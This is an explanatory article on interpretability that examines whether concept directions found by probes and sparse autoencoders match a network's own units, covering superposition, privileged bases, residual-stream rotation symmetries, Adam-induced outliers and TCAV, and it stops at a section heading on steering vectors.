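# Debugging neural networks with concept directions, and whether those directions are the network's real units

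## Activations, directions and what a "true basis" would be

A neural network repeatedly turns one list of numbers into another. Interpretability researchers search those lists for patterns that track concepts people can name, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a reply has turned abusive. Much of the search is for *directions*, which are fixed weighted sums of the numbers that go up when the concept is present and down when it is absent. Someone debugging the network can measure such a sum, change it, and look for the part of the network that contributes to it. It is harder to tell whether the network itself computes with the same directions.

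Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". The subject is "keys", so the verb should be "are". The output alone doesn't show what went wrong. Perhaps the network never represented "keys" as plural, or perhaps it did and the nearer, singular "cabinet" overrode it. An investigator who had a direction for "plural subject" could read its value after every word and see where it dropped.

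The search looks manageable for subject-verb agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed agreement through the training of pythia-1b, a small open language model, and found that 18 neurons and a single attention head can capture the main channel for it. The model learns agreement within the first 2% of training and stays good at it, but the internal mechanism keeps reorganising. So different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and we can infer little about which one the model is using from the fact that it gets the verb right.

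### The numbers inside a transformer

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which keep a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each block of the network computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running sum.

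The blocks are of two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention block consists of several *heads*, which move information from one token's vector to another's. In the cabinet sentence, attention has to carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to the place where the model picks the verb. An MLP block works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a new, usually longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. One simple nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of the new list, after the nonlinear function is applied, is a *neuron*.

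An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point in its processing for one token. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and a *direction* is a vector in that space. *Projecting* an activation onto a direction of length one means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a projection of 0 on (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the activation. A neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in one entry and zeros in the rest. In some parts of a network, the architecture singles out these neuron directions, which then form a *privileged basis*.

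A *basis* of a d-dimensional space is a set of exactly d directions that combine to give each activation in exactly one way. An *overcomplete dictionary* has more than d directions, so it doesn't guarantee a unique combination. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in a plane: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The point (1, 0) is one unit of red, but it is also two units of red plus one each of green and blue. Choosing between these combinations requires another rule, usually to prefer the *sparse* one, which uses the fewest directions. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rebuild activations from a large dictionary, apply a version of this rule.

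### Three uses of one word

Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "feature", which some authors use for a nameable property of the input, some for a direction, and others for a part the network computes with. People switch between these meanings without noticing, so a paper that reports a direction for "plural subject" can sound as if it had found a part the network computes with.

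Papers define "feature" differently. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as a function that assigns a number to a text, so "is about dogs" is a feature even if no network represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, thought that kind of definition too loose, because it would count arbitrary mixtures as features. They thought that limiting features to properties humans understand was too narrow, since AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of their own, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

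From here on, a *concept* is a property of the input or output that a person can name, and a *direction* is a vector in activation space. *Feature* refers only to a supposed unit of the network's own computation. So a concept can have a good direction without being a feature, and a feature may have no name.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". The modern form of the idea is the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that an activation is approximately a sum

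activation ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

in which each w is the direction for one concept and each x is the strength of that concept in the present input. The strengths may depend on the text in a very complicated way. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that his team's earlier wording had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly. He thought the linear behaviour mattered far more, and it consists of two testable properties.

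*Composition as addition* means that when two concepts are present together, their contributions add. If this holds, changing "key" to "keys" should shift the activation by about the same vector in a sentence about cabinets as in one about pianos. *Intensity as scaling* means that a longer contribution along the same direction represents more of the same concept, so a furious sentence would have a longer contribution along an anger direction than a mildly angry one. Scaling can fail even where a direction is easy to find. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions along which a network stores a value, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling a cosine gives the cosine of a different angle, or a number that isn't a cosine, rather than a stronger version of the original.

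In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several. The weak form can't be refuted this way, because its defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis becomes testable only when someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data.

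Their best illustration is a small network that earlier researchers had trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from activations, could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the probes were trained instead to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their color, which a human would try first. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

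"The direction for cat" is also ambiguous, because the vector used to store a concept may point in a different direction from the vector used to read it back. This matters a good deal in debugging. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1), for instance, a text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the activation (5, 3). Projecting this activation onto the cat direction gives 5, because the happy direction adds 3 to the reading. Taking the dot product with (1, −1) instead gives 2, the correct strength.

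### Polysemantic neurons and the toy model of 2022

Researchers have to search for directions because many neurons do not stand for a single concept. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a *polysemantic* vision neuron, which activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though these have nothing obvious in common. The most influential explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, so that each neuron takes part in several of them.

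Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can happen, using a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n made-up numbers, each standing for one feature of an imagined larger network. Every xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, with m entries. The same matrix, transposed, then expands it again:

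x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable constants, the biases, and each column of W is the direction that one feature receives. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network does well if it can recover its input after the squeeze, above all the parts that count most.

How the network represents five features in two dimensions depends on their sparsity. When the features are nearly always active, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

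*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of why sparsity makes packing features together worthwhile. Suppose a network must store two features in a single number, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store the first feature and always guess 0 for the second, which gives an average squared error of p. Or it could store the difference, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are active. In that case h is 0 and the network misses both, for a total squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². If each feature is active a tenth of the time, storing the difference gives an error of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for storing only the first feature. The break-even point is p = 1/2.

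Without the ReLU, the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues describe a balance in their network between *feature benefit*, the gain from representing one more feature, and *interference*, the error from overlap. In a purely linear network, interference always cancels or outweighs the benefit of representing more features than dimensions. With a ReLU, negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero. This is why opposite pairs come first. In the pentagon, each direction also overlaps positively with its two neighbours, by about 0.31, and the trained network suppresses this leakage with slightly negative biases. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, each of the five features then has two fifths of a dimension.

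Few nearly perpendicular directions fit in two dimensions, but the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions that grows as k² log m is enough to read all of them with linear probes. A nonlinear decoder can do it with a number that grows as k log(m/k). In both cases, the number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but much faster with the number active at once.

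Elhage and colleagues conjectured from their results that trained networks are in some sense noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks. They cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They had put the features into their experiment themselves, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

The conjecture became a standard reason for studying learned dictionaries instead of neurons, but researchers now dispute whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real models. The toy model shows that packing produces polysemantic neurons, but not that polysemantic neurons imply packing. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features, each on its own neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and nothing is packed. Polysemantic neurons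 also appear in small models with more dimensions than they need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, also warns against inferring packing from polysemantic neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoders provide, which weakens the case for abandoning neurons.

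### What would count as a true basis

People who ask for a network's "true basis" want a list of its features in the strict sense. The phrase is loose, because under superposition the list would be an overcomplete dictionary rather than a basis. Such a list would have to meet four conditions.

A true basis would have to be unique. Two teams that study the same network under the same assumptions should find the same directions, apart from trivial differences in order, sign and scale. Reading a feature's value accurately doesn't guarantee this. Shi and colleagues note that one can sometimes recover the value even when the data don't determine which dictionary generated the activations.

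The list would also have to include everything of consequence, which is hard to achieve in a large model. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its Claude models and identified 13 million "features", or more precisely *latents*, the autoencoder's learned units. Some matched neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there for which the team had found no matching latents. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained, though he conceded that the rarest might be impossible to find. The estimate assumes that a network has a separate feature for each coffee shop it can answer questions about, but that assumption is part of the hypothesis and itself needs to be established.

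The entries of a true basis must also not divide further. To Elhage and colleagues, "cat" and "car" look like two features and "cat + car" like a mixture, but most cases are less obvious. A direction for "plural subject" might split into one for plural nouns and one for plural pronouns, and these might split again by position in the sentence. In a true basis, the splitting must stop because of the network's structure, not just because the dictionary has run out of entries.

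Finally, the network has to use the directions in its own computation. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A probe can provide evidence only of formation, because later layers may ignore the information it finds in an activation. To show use, an experimenter has to change the activation along the direction and observe the matching change in the output. Shi and colleagues require more of a full explanation, which must also predict the results of interventions not used to construct it.

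A candidate can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The neurons of an MLP block are unique because the architecture fixes them. They are also complete, because their values make up the whole activation and the next matrix multiplies every one of them. But a neuron that is active for both cats and cars looks like a poor candidate for an indivisible unit. A direction for "plural subject" could have a real effect on the verb without belonging to any complete list of directions. That effect may be enough for someone who only wants the model to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

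## Which parts of a network have natural axes

An investigator who wants to follow "plural subject" through the cabinet sentence has to choose where in the network to read it. In some places it makes sense to study a single entry of the activation, because the architecture treats it differently from a mixture of entries. In other places, someone could mix all the entries together and adjust the weights to match, and the network would still give exactly the same outputs. The value of a single entry there depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights the network happens to use, and in a few places the angle between two directions does too.

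This suggests testing any measurement inside a network by finding a second set of weights that computes the same function and checking whether the measurement stays the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* requires claims about a model to pass this test. One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the trained network. The paper accepts this, but asks for evidence that the geometry recurs across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than a single run.

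### Neurons

An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each entry separately, which singles out axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees anticlockwise, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change because neither entry is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so a network that applied its ReLUs in rotated coordinates would compute a different function.

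This makes the neurons a privileged basis. One can still rotate the neurons' values after the nonlinear function and apply the inverse rotation to the next matrix. But the weights can't fully absorb such a rotation, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, because the nonlinear function lies between the rotation and the earlier matrix.

Some changes to the neurons leave the network's output the same without mixing one neuron with another. One can renumber the neurons, so neuron 4,317 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 4,317 in another. With ReLU, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Many recent language models use *gated* MLPs, which compute two lists of numbers and multiply them entry by entry. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that even a neuron's sign is arbitrary in these MLPs, because flipping it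 in one of the lists and again in the output matrix doesn't change the result.

So it makes sense to ask what a neuron responds to, though a single neuron may still respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues stressed in 2022 that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it.

### The residual stream

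Blocks read from the residual stream and write to it only through matrices, apart from a normalisation step. Write x for the stream, W_in for the matrix with which an MLP block reads it, σ for the nonlinear function and W_out for the matrix that writes the result back. Now rotate the stream by a matrix Q, whose transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation. Replace W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The block then produces

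Qx + Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q(x + W_out σ(W_in x))

because QᵀQ cancels. The neurons receive the same numbers as before, and the new stream is the old one, rotated. If the stream is (3, 4), for instance, a neuron with reading weights (1, 0) receives 3. After a quarter turn the stream is (−4, 3) and the weights are (0, 1), so the neuron still receives 3.

The same trick works for attention. Since every block adds to one running sum, all of them have to use the same rotation. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a coupled rotation of every matrix that reads from or writes to that sum, including the ones that supply the initial token vectors and read out the next token.

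Normalisation complicates the argument slightly. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length and so doesn't change under rotation. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. This would single out the axes, but one can fold the gains into the next matrix before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which distinguishes one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *SliceGPT* (2024) avoids this by folding the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

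Engineers use this freedom to compress models. *SliceGPT* rotates a model so that rows and columns of its matrices can be deleted, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model so that four-bit numbers can hold its values. If the rotations changed the model's function, both methods would damage the model before compressing it.

Changes to the weights can compensate only for rotations, because a stretch affects the normalisation of different vectors differently. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. If we double the first entry of each, their lengths become about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm would then divide them by different numbers, and no fixed change to the weights could correct both.

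By design, no single coordinate of the residual stream has a special meaning. A direction can still mean "plural subject", provided that it rotates with everything else.

### Where even angles are arbitrary

Researchers often compare directions by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Applying the same rotation to both vectors doesn't change it, so it passes the test in the residual stream.

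A purely linear readout has no natural axes. In the last step of a language model, each possible next token has a vector, and its dot product with a vector for the text so far gives that token's score. The scores determine the probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the scores stay the same if we multiply all the token vectors by any invertible matrix A and the text vectors by its inverse transpose.

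Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. A text with the vector (4, 1) gives them scores of 5 and 3. Doubling the first entry of both token vectors and halving that of the text vector changes the tokens to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the text to (2, 1). The scores are still 5 and 3, but the cosine between the tokens is now 0.6.

The gains of the final normalisation can absorb this stretch, so just folding them into the readout matrix can change the cosines between token vectors. For a general A, the network would need an extra matrix before the readout. Either way, the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't be used to choose between the two versions' angles.

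Attention heads have the same freedom inside them. A head computes a *query* for one token and a *key* for another, and their dot product determines how much information passes between the two. One can apply any invertible map to the queries and undo it in the keys. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists a second freedom of this kind, between the *values*, which are the vectors a head passes along, and the matrix that writes them to the stream.

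Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which turn pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This restricts any rotation of the axes to those pairs. But doubling the queries in one pair and halving the keys there still leaves the attention scores unchanged, so the cosines of queries and keys remain arbitrary.

This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that produce identical outputs, so the cosines can't explain the model's computation. The paper doesn't dispute that KeyDiff works.

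### The causal inner product

If the probabilities don't determine which angles are meaningful at the readout, we need another way to choose them. Park and colleagues start from concepts that can vary independently, which they call *causally separable*. Male-to-female and English-to-French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't make both changes at once. They look for an inner product, a generalised dot product, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles.

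To find one, they assume that learning one such concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals nothing about the other. That a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, one suitable formula is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much each entry varies over the vocabulary and how the entries vary together.

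This removes the effect of a stretch. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their covariance matrix is the identity, so the formula gives the ordinary dot product, and the inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0. Doubling the first entry of every token raises that entry's variance from 1 to 4. The formula divides the product of the first entries by that variance, so the inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 4/4 − 1 = 0, the same as before the stretch.

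Multiplying by C⁻¹ also converts the direction used to read a concept into the one used to change it, which addresses the earlier problem that the vectors for storing and reading a concept point in different directions. Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, word pairs that differed only in that concept pointed in a common direction more than random pairs did. Adding the resulting male-to-female vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", adding enough of the vector removed "king" from the five most likely next words.

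In d dimensions, requiring right angles leaves d numbers in the formula free, and Park and colleagues had no principle for setting them. They also studied only the final readout, not the intermediate layers where most debugging happens.

They also found that most of their 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, with exceptions among related concepts such as verb forms. This evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated a follow-up paper's analysis of a different model, Gemma-2B, using categories that should not behave this way, including a random collection containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories also came out nearly orthogonal, as did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and concepts in an untrained readout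 matrix.

An inner product that divides by the covariance pushes token vectors apart, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This objection applies to any argument that concepts are independent because their inner product is small, but not to the steering results, which measured changes in the output. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages are largely separable under this inner product in three multilingual models. Made-up contrasts would be the natural comparison.

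### What a cosine can show

A cosine of 0.03 between the directions for "plural subject" and "toxic persona" does not show that the model represents them independently. If both directions come from the residual stream, their cosine is at least well defined. But cosines between random directions are typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.028 in a stream with 1,280 dimensions, so two random directions would often be as far from a right angle as these. A cosine of 0.6 is much less likely to arise by chance, but if it came from the keys of an attention head, an equivalent version of the same model could give 0.

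Comparing a probe with a steering vector is also difficult because, although both are lists of d numbers, they change differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first coordinate, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it is a displacement and stretches with the space. A probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1), because it has to give the same reading as before. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8. Under a rotation they change in the same way, so the comparison is reliable in the residual stream, but not in parts of the network where the axes can be stretched.

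Lengths change more easily than angles, because even uniform rescaling alters them. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions that a set of directions spans, so this is one of the few geometric facts an investigator can report from anywhere in the network.

### Early tests on image classifiers

A privileged basis does not guarantee that concepts line up with it, and the first well-known study of the question found that they did not. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched images outside the training set for those that most activated a given unit, then did the same for random directions, which mix all the units of the layer. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the top images for one unit might share a rounded lower stroke, but the top images for a random direction had just as much in common. The result was similar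 for AlexNet, an influential classifier of photographs. The researchers concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning.

But they judged the images by eye. The few images that score highest on any direction probably resemble one another in some way, and a person looking for a common theme will usually find one.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well units matched concepts instead of judging by eye. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the places where a concept appeared. If the overlap was more than 4% of their combined area, the unit counted as a detector for that concept. This threshold is lenient, though Bau and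 colleagues found that other thresholds didn't change how networks ranked. At the layer they later rotated, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people could interpret.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the angle grew. Yet the rotated layer contained the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, found a drop in both networks it tested.

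By this measure, single units matched labelled concepts far better than random mixtures of units did. The result is for a layer with an elementwise nonlinearity, where there was reason to expect it. The method kept only the best label for each unit, so the result doesn't imply that every unit had one meaning.

### Why residual streams have preferred axes anyway

Researchers kept finding coordinates with enormous values in the residual stream, which shouldn't favor any particular axes. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few of these outlier dimensions, which involved less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, badly disrupted its performance. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates instead of being concentrated in one.

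Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why some dimensions of the stream take unusually large values. They used a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these dimensions reached values beyond ±6 somewhere in the test text. They also used a more general measure, *kurtosis*, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. If the activations were sums of features in random directions, their entries should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the real activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the team rotated them at random.

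LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers because it subtracts an average, but they still appeared when the team trained a model with a normalisation that treats all rotations of the axes alike. Limited numerical precision was another possible cause, since it might favour keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates. But when the team rotated all the weights of a finished model, its loss barely changed.

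The most informative experiment added fixed rotations to the network during training. In one model, every block rotated the stream into the same new coordinates before reading it and rotated its output back before writing. The stream then had a kurtosis of about 3, while the coordinates in which the blocks computed had the usual outliers. In another model, each block had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original. So the outliers arise when many layers share coordinates during training, and the network doesn't need them to perform well.

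The remaining possible source of natural axes is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language models train with Adam, which keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step is the same size for both weights, so it goes along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates until the gradient is (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is the direction (3, 4) in the old coordinates. Adam's direction therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in both cases.

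In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the residual stream's privileged basis to Adam, having reached that conclusion by elimination. Later experiments changed the optimiser directly. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024), Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories with stochastic gradient descent and found no privileged basis in its residual stream. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its averages in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the outliers. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) started two copies of a transformer with different but equivalent query and key matrices. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

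There is now strong evidence that Adam causes at least the outliers. Singh also shows that Muon, a newer optimiser, treats rotated coordinates alike, as gradient descent does, so findings from Adam-trained streams may not carry over to Muon-trained ones. The axes may also help Adam train. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains worse under some random rotations of the weights, though other rotations do no harm.

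However, an outlier need not track a concept. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the stream's coordinates carry meaning. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models and matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another. On held-out sentences, the matched coordinates had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original coordinates also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, slightly better than rotated ones did.

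The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found did much better than the original axes in every model, so they call the axes only "partially canonical". In a separate set of models, the preference for the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. A coordinate of the residual stream is therefore a slightly better place to look for "plural subject" than a random direction, but most concepts one wants to read there don't align with the axes. MLP neurons are stronger candidates for natural axes because of the network's design, and several research groups returned to them in 2026.

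The table summarises how much freedom each location leaves, assuming that the normalisation gains have moved into the neighbouring matrices.

| Where one reads | What can change without affecting the outputs | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Their order; also their scale with ReLU, and their scale and sign in gated MLPs | One neuron's responses to different inputs, and the effect of removing it |
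| Residual stream | One rotation or reflection, shared by all layers | Lengths, angles and projections on a direction; single coordinates only with caution |
| Queries and keys of one head | Any invertible map, undone on the other side; fewer with rotary embeddings | Query–key dot products, but not cosines among keys or among queries |
| Values of one head | Any invertible map, undone in the output matrix | What the head writes to the residual stream |
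| Token vectors at the final readout | Any invertible map, undone in the text vectors, if only the probabilities have to stay the same | Differences between scores, or angles under a stated inner product such as the causal one |

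## Finding directions with labelled examples and with sparse autoencoders

There are two ways to find a "plural subject" direction at a given place in a model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. One is to collect sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, and compute a direction that separates the two groups. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder on a large amount of unlabelled text, which gives thousands of directions at once, and then work out what each one tracks. Interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders from 2023 until early 2025, when direct comparisons showed that labelled methods that take little compute were better at detecting and steering concepts that people could specify in advance.

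### Averages and probes

Labels for subject-verb agreement are easy to get. The investigator writes pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", runs the model on each, and saves the activation at "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. Both phrases end in the same word, so that word can't explain a difference between the singular and plural activations.

The simplest direction is the *difference of means*, which is the average activation for the plural sentences minus the average for the singular ones. Projecting a new activation onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations steers the model. Computing the direction requires no training, and whatever varies equally in both groups tends to cancel out. But if the plural sentences are also longer, the direction will partly track length.

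A *linear probe* learns its direction by trial and error. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

which turns a weighted sum of the activation x into a probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The direction is w.

These methods can give quite different directions from the same examples. Suppose activations have two coordinates, which average (1, 0) for plural examples and (0, 0) for singular ones. The difference of means is (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because some other property of the sentence raises both. On the first coordinate alone, the group averages are one standard deviation apart. If the groups are equally large and normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify 69%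 of sentences correctly.

The second coordinate says nothing about plurality by itself, but it contains most of the same noise as the first, so we can use it to cancel that noise. The averages of x₁ − 0.9x₂ still differ by 1, while the variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The groups are now 2.3 standard deviations apart, and accuracy rises to 87%. In general, the best linear reader for two such groups is

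w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages. Here it points along (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from the difference of means.

Although (1, −0.9) is the better direction for reading the concept, it is worse for changing it. Adding (1, 0) to the average singular activation produces the average plural one. Adding (1, −0.9) instead gives the same first coordinate but a second coordinate of −0.9. Among plural activations with that first coordinate, the second coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so −0.9 is about two standard deviations from the mean. Later layers rarely receive such an activation and may respond unpredictably.

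So one concept can have several defensible directions, even with perfect labels and unlimited data. With limited data there are more, because probes usually include *regularisation*, which discourages large weights so that the probe doesn't fit chance patterns in a small sample. One simple version adds a constant to each variance in Σ. In this example, a constant of 1 moves the best reader to (2, −0.9), 24 degrees from the difference of means, and a very large constant aligns it with the difference of means. The direction an investigator finds for plural subjects therefore depends partly on a setting they may hardly think about.

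### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed TCAV, a test of whether a concept that can be read from a direction in a network's activations also affects the network's decision. To test whether stripes affect an image classifier's score for "zebra", an analyst collects a few dozen photographs of striped things and a set of random ones, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations at a chosen layer. The *concept activation vector*, v, is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary.

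The next step measures how the zebra score would change if the activation moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for photograph x, h is the function the rest of the network uses to turn that activation into the zebra score, and the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate of the activation. If the gradient is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity S is 2. The *TCAV score* is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. It does not depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on the zebra score for every zebra photograph has a TCAV score of 1.

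Any set of photographs, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and accept a concept only if its average score differs from 0.5 in a statistical test. In two widely used classifiers, the method linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds.

The repetitions filter out erratic directions, but a stable direction can still mislead. Suppose, in the two-dimensional example, that the class score equals the second coordinate. The concept doesn't change that coordinate on average, so a step along the difference of means has no effect on the score. But the classifier's direction, (1, −0.9), scaled to length one, gives a sensitivity of about −0.67 for every input. The TCAV score would be 0 in nearly every run, and this result would pass the test as evidence that the concept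 counts against the class. An analyst can check for this by also computing S with the difference of means.

### Training a vector to steer

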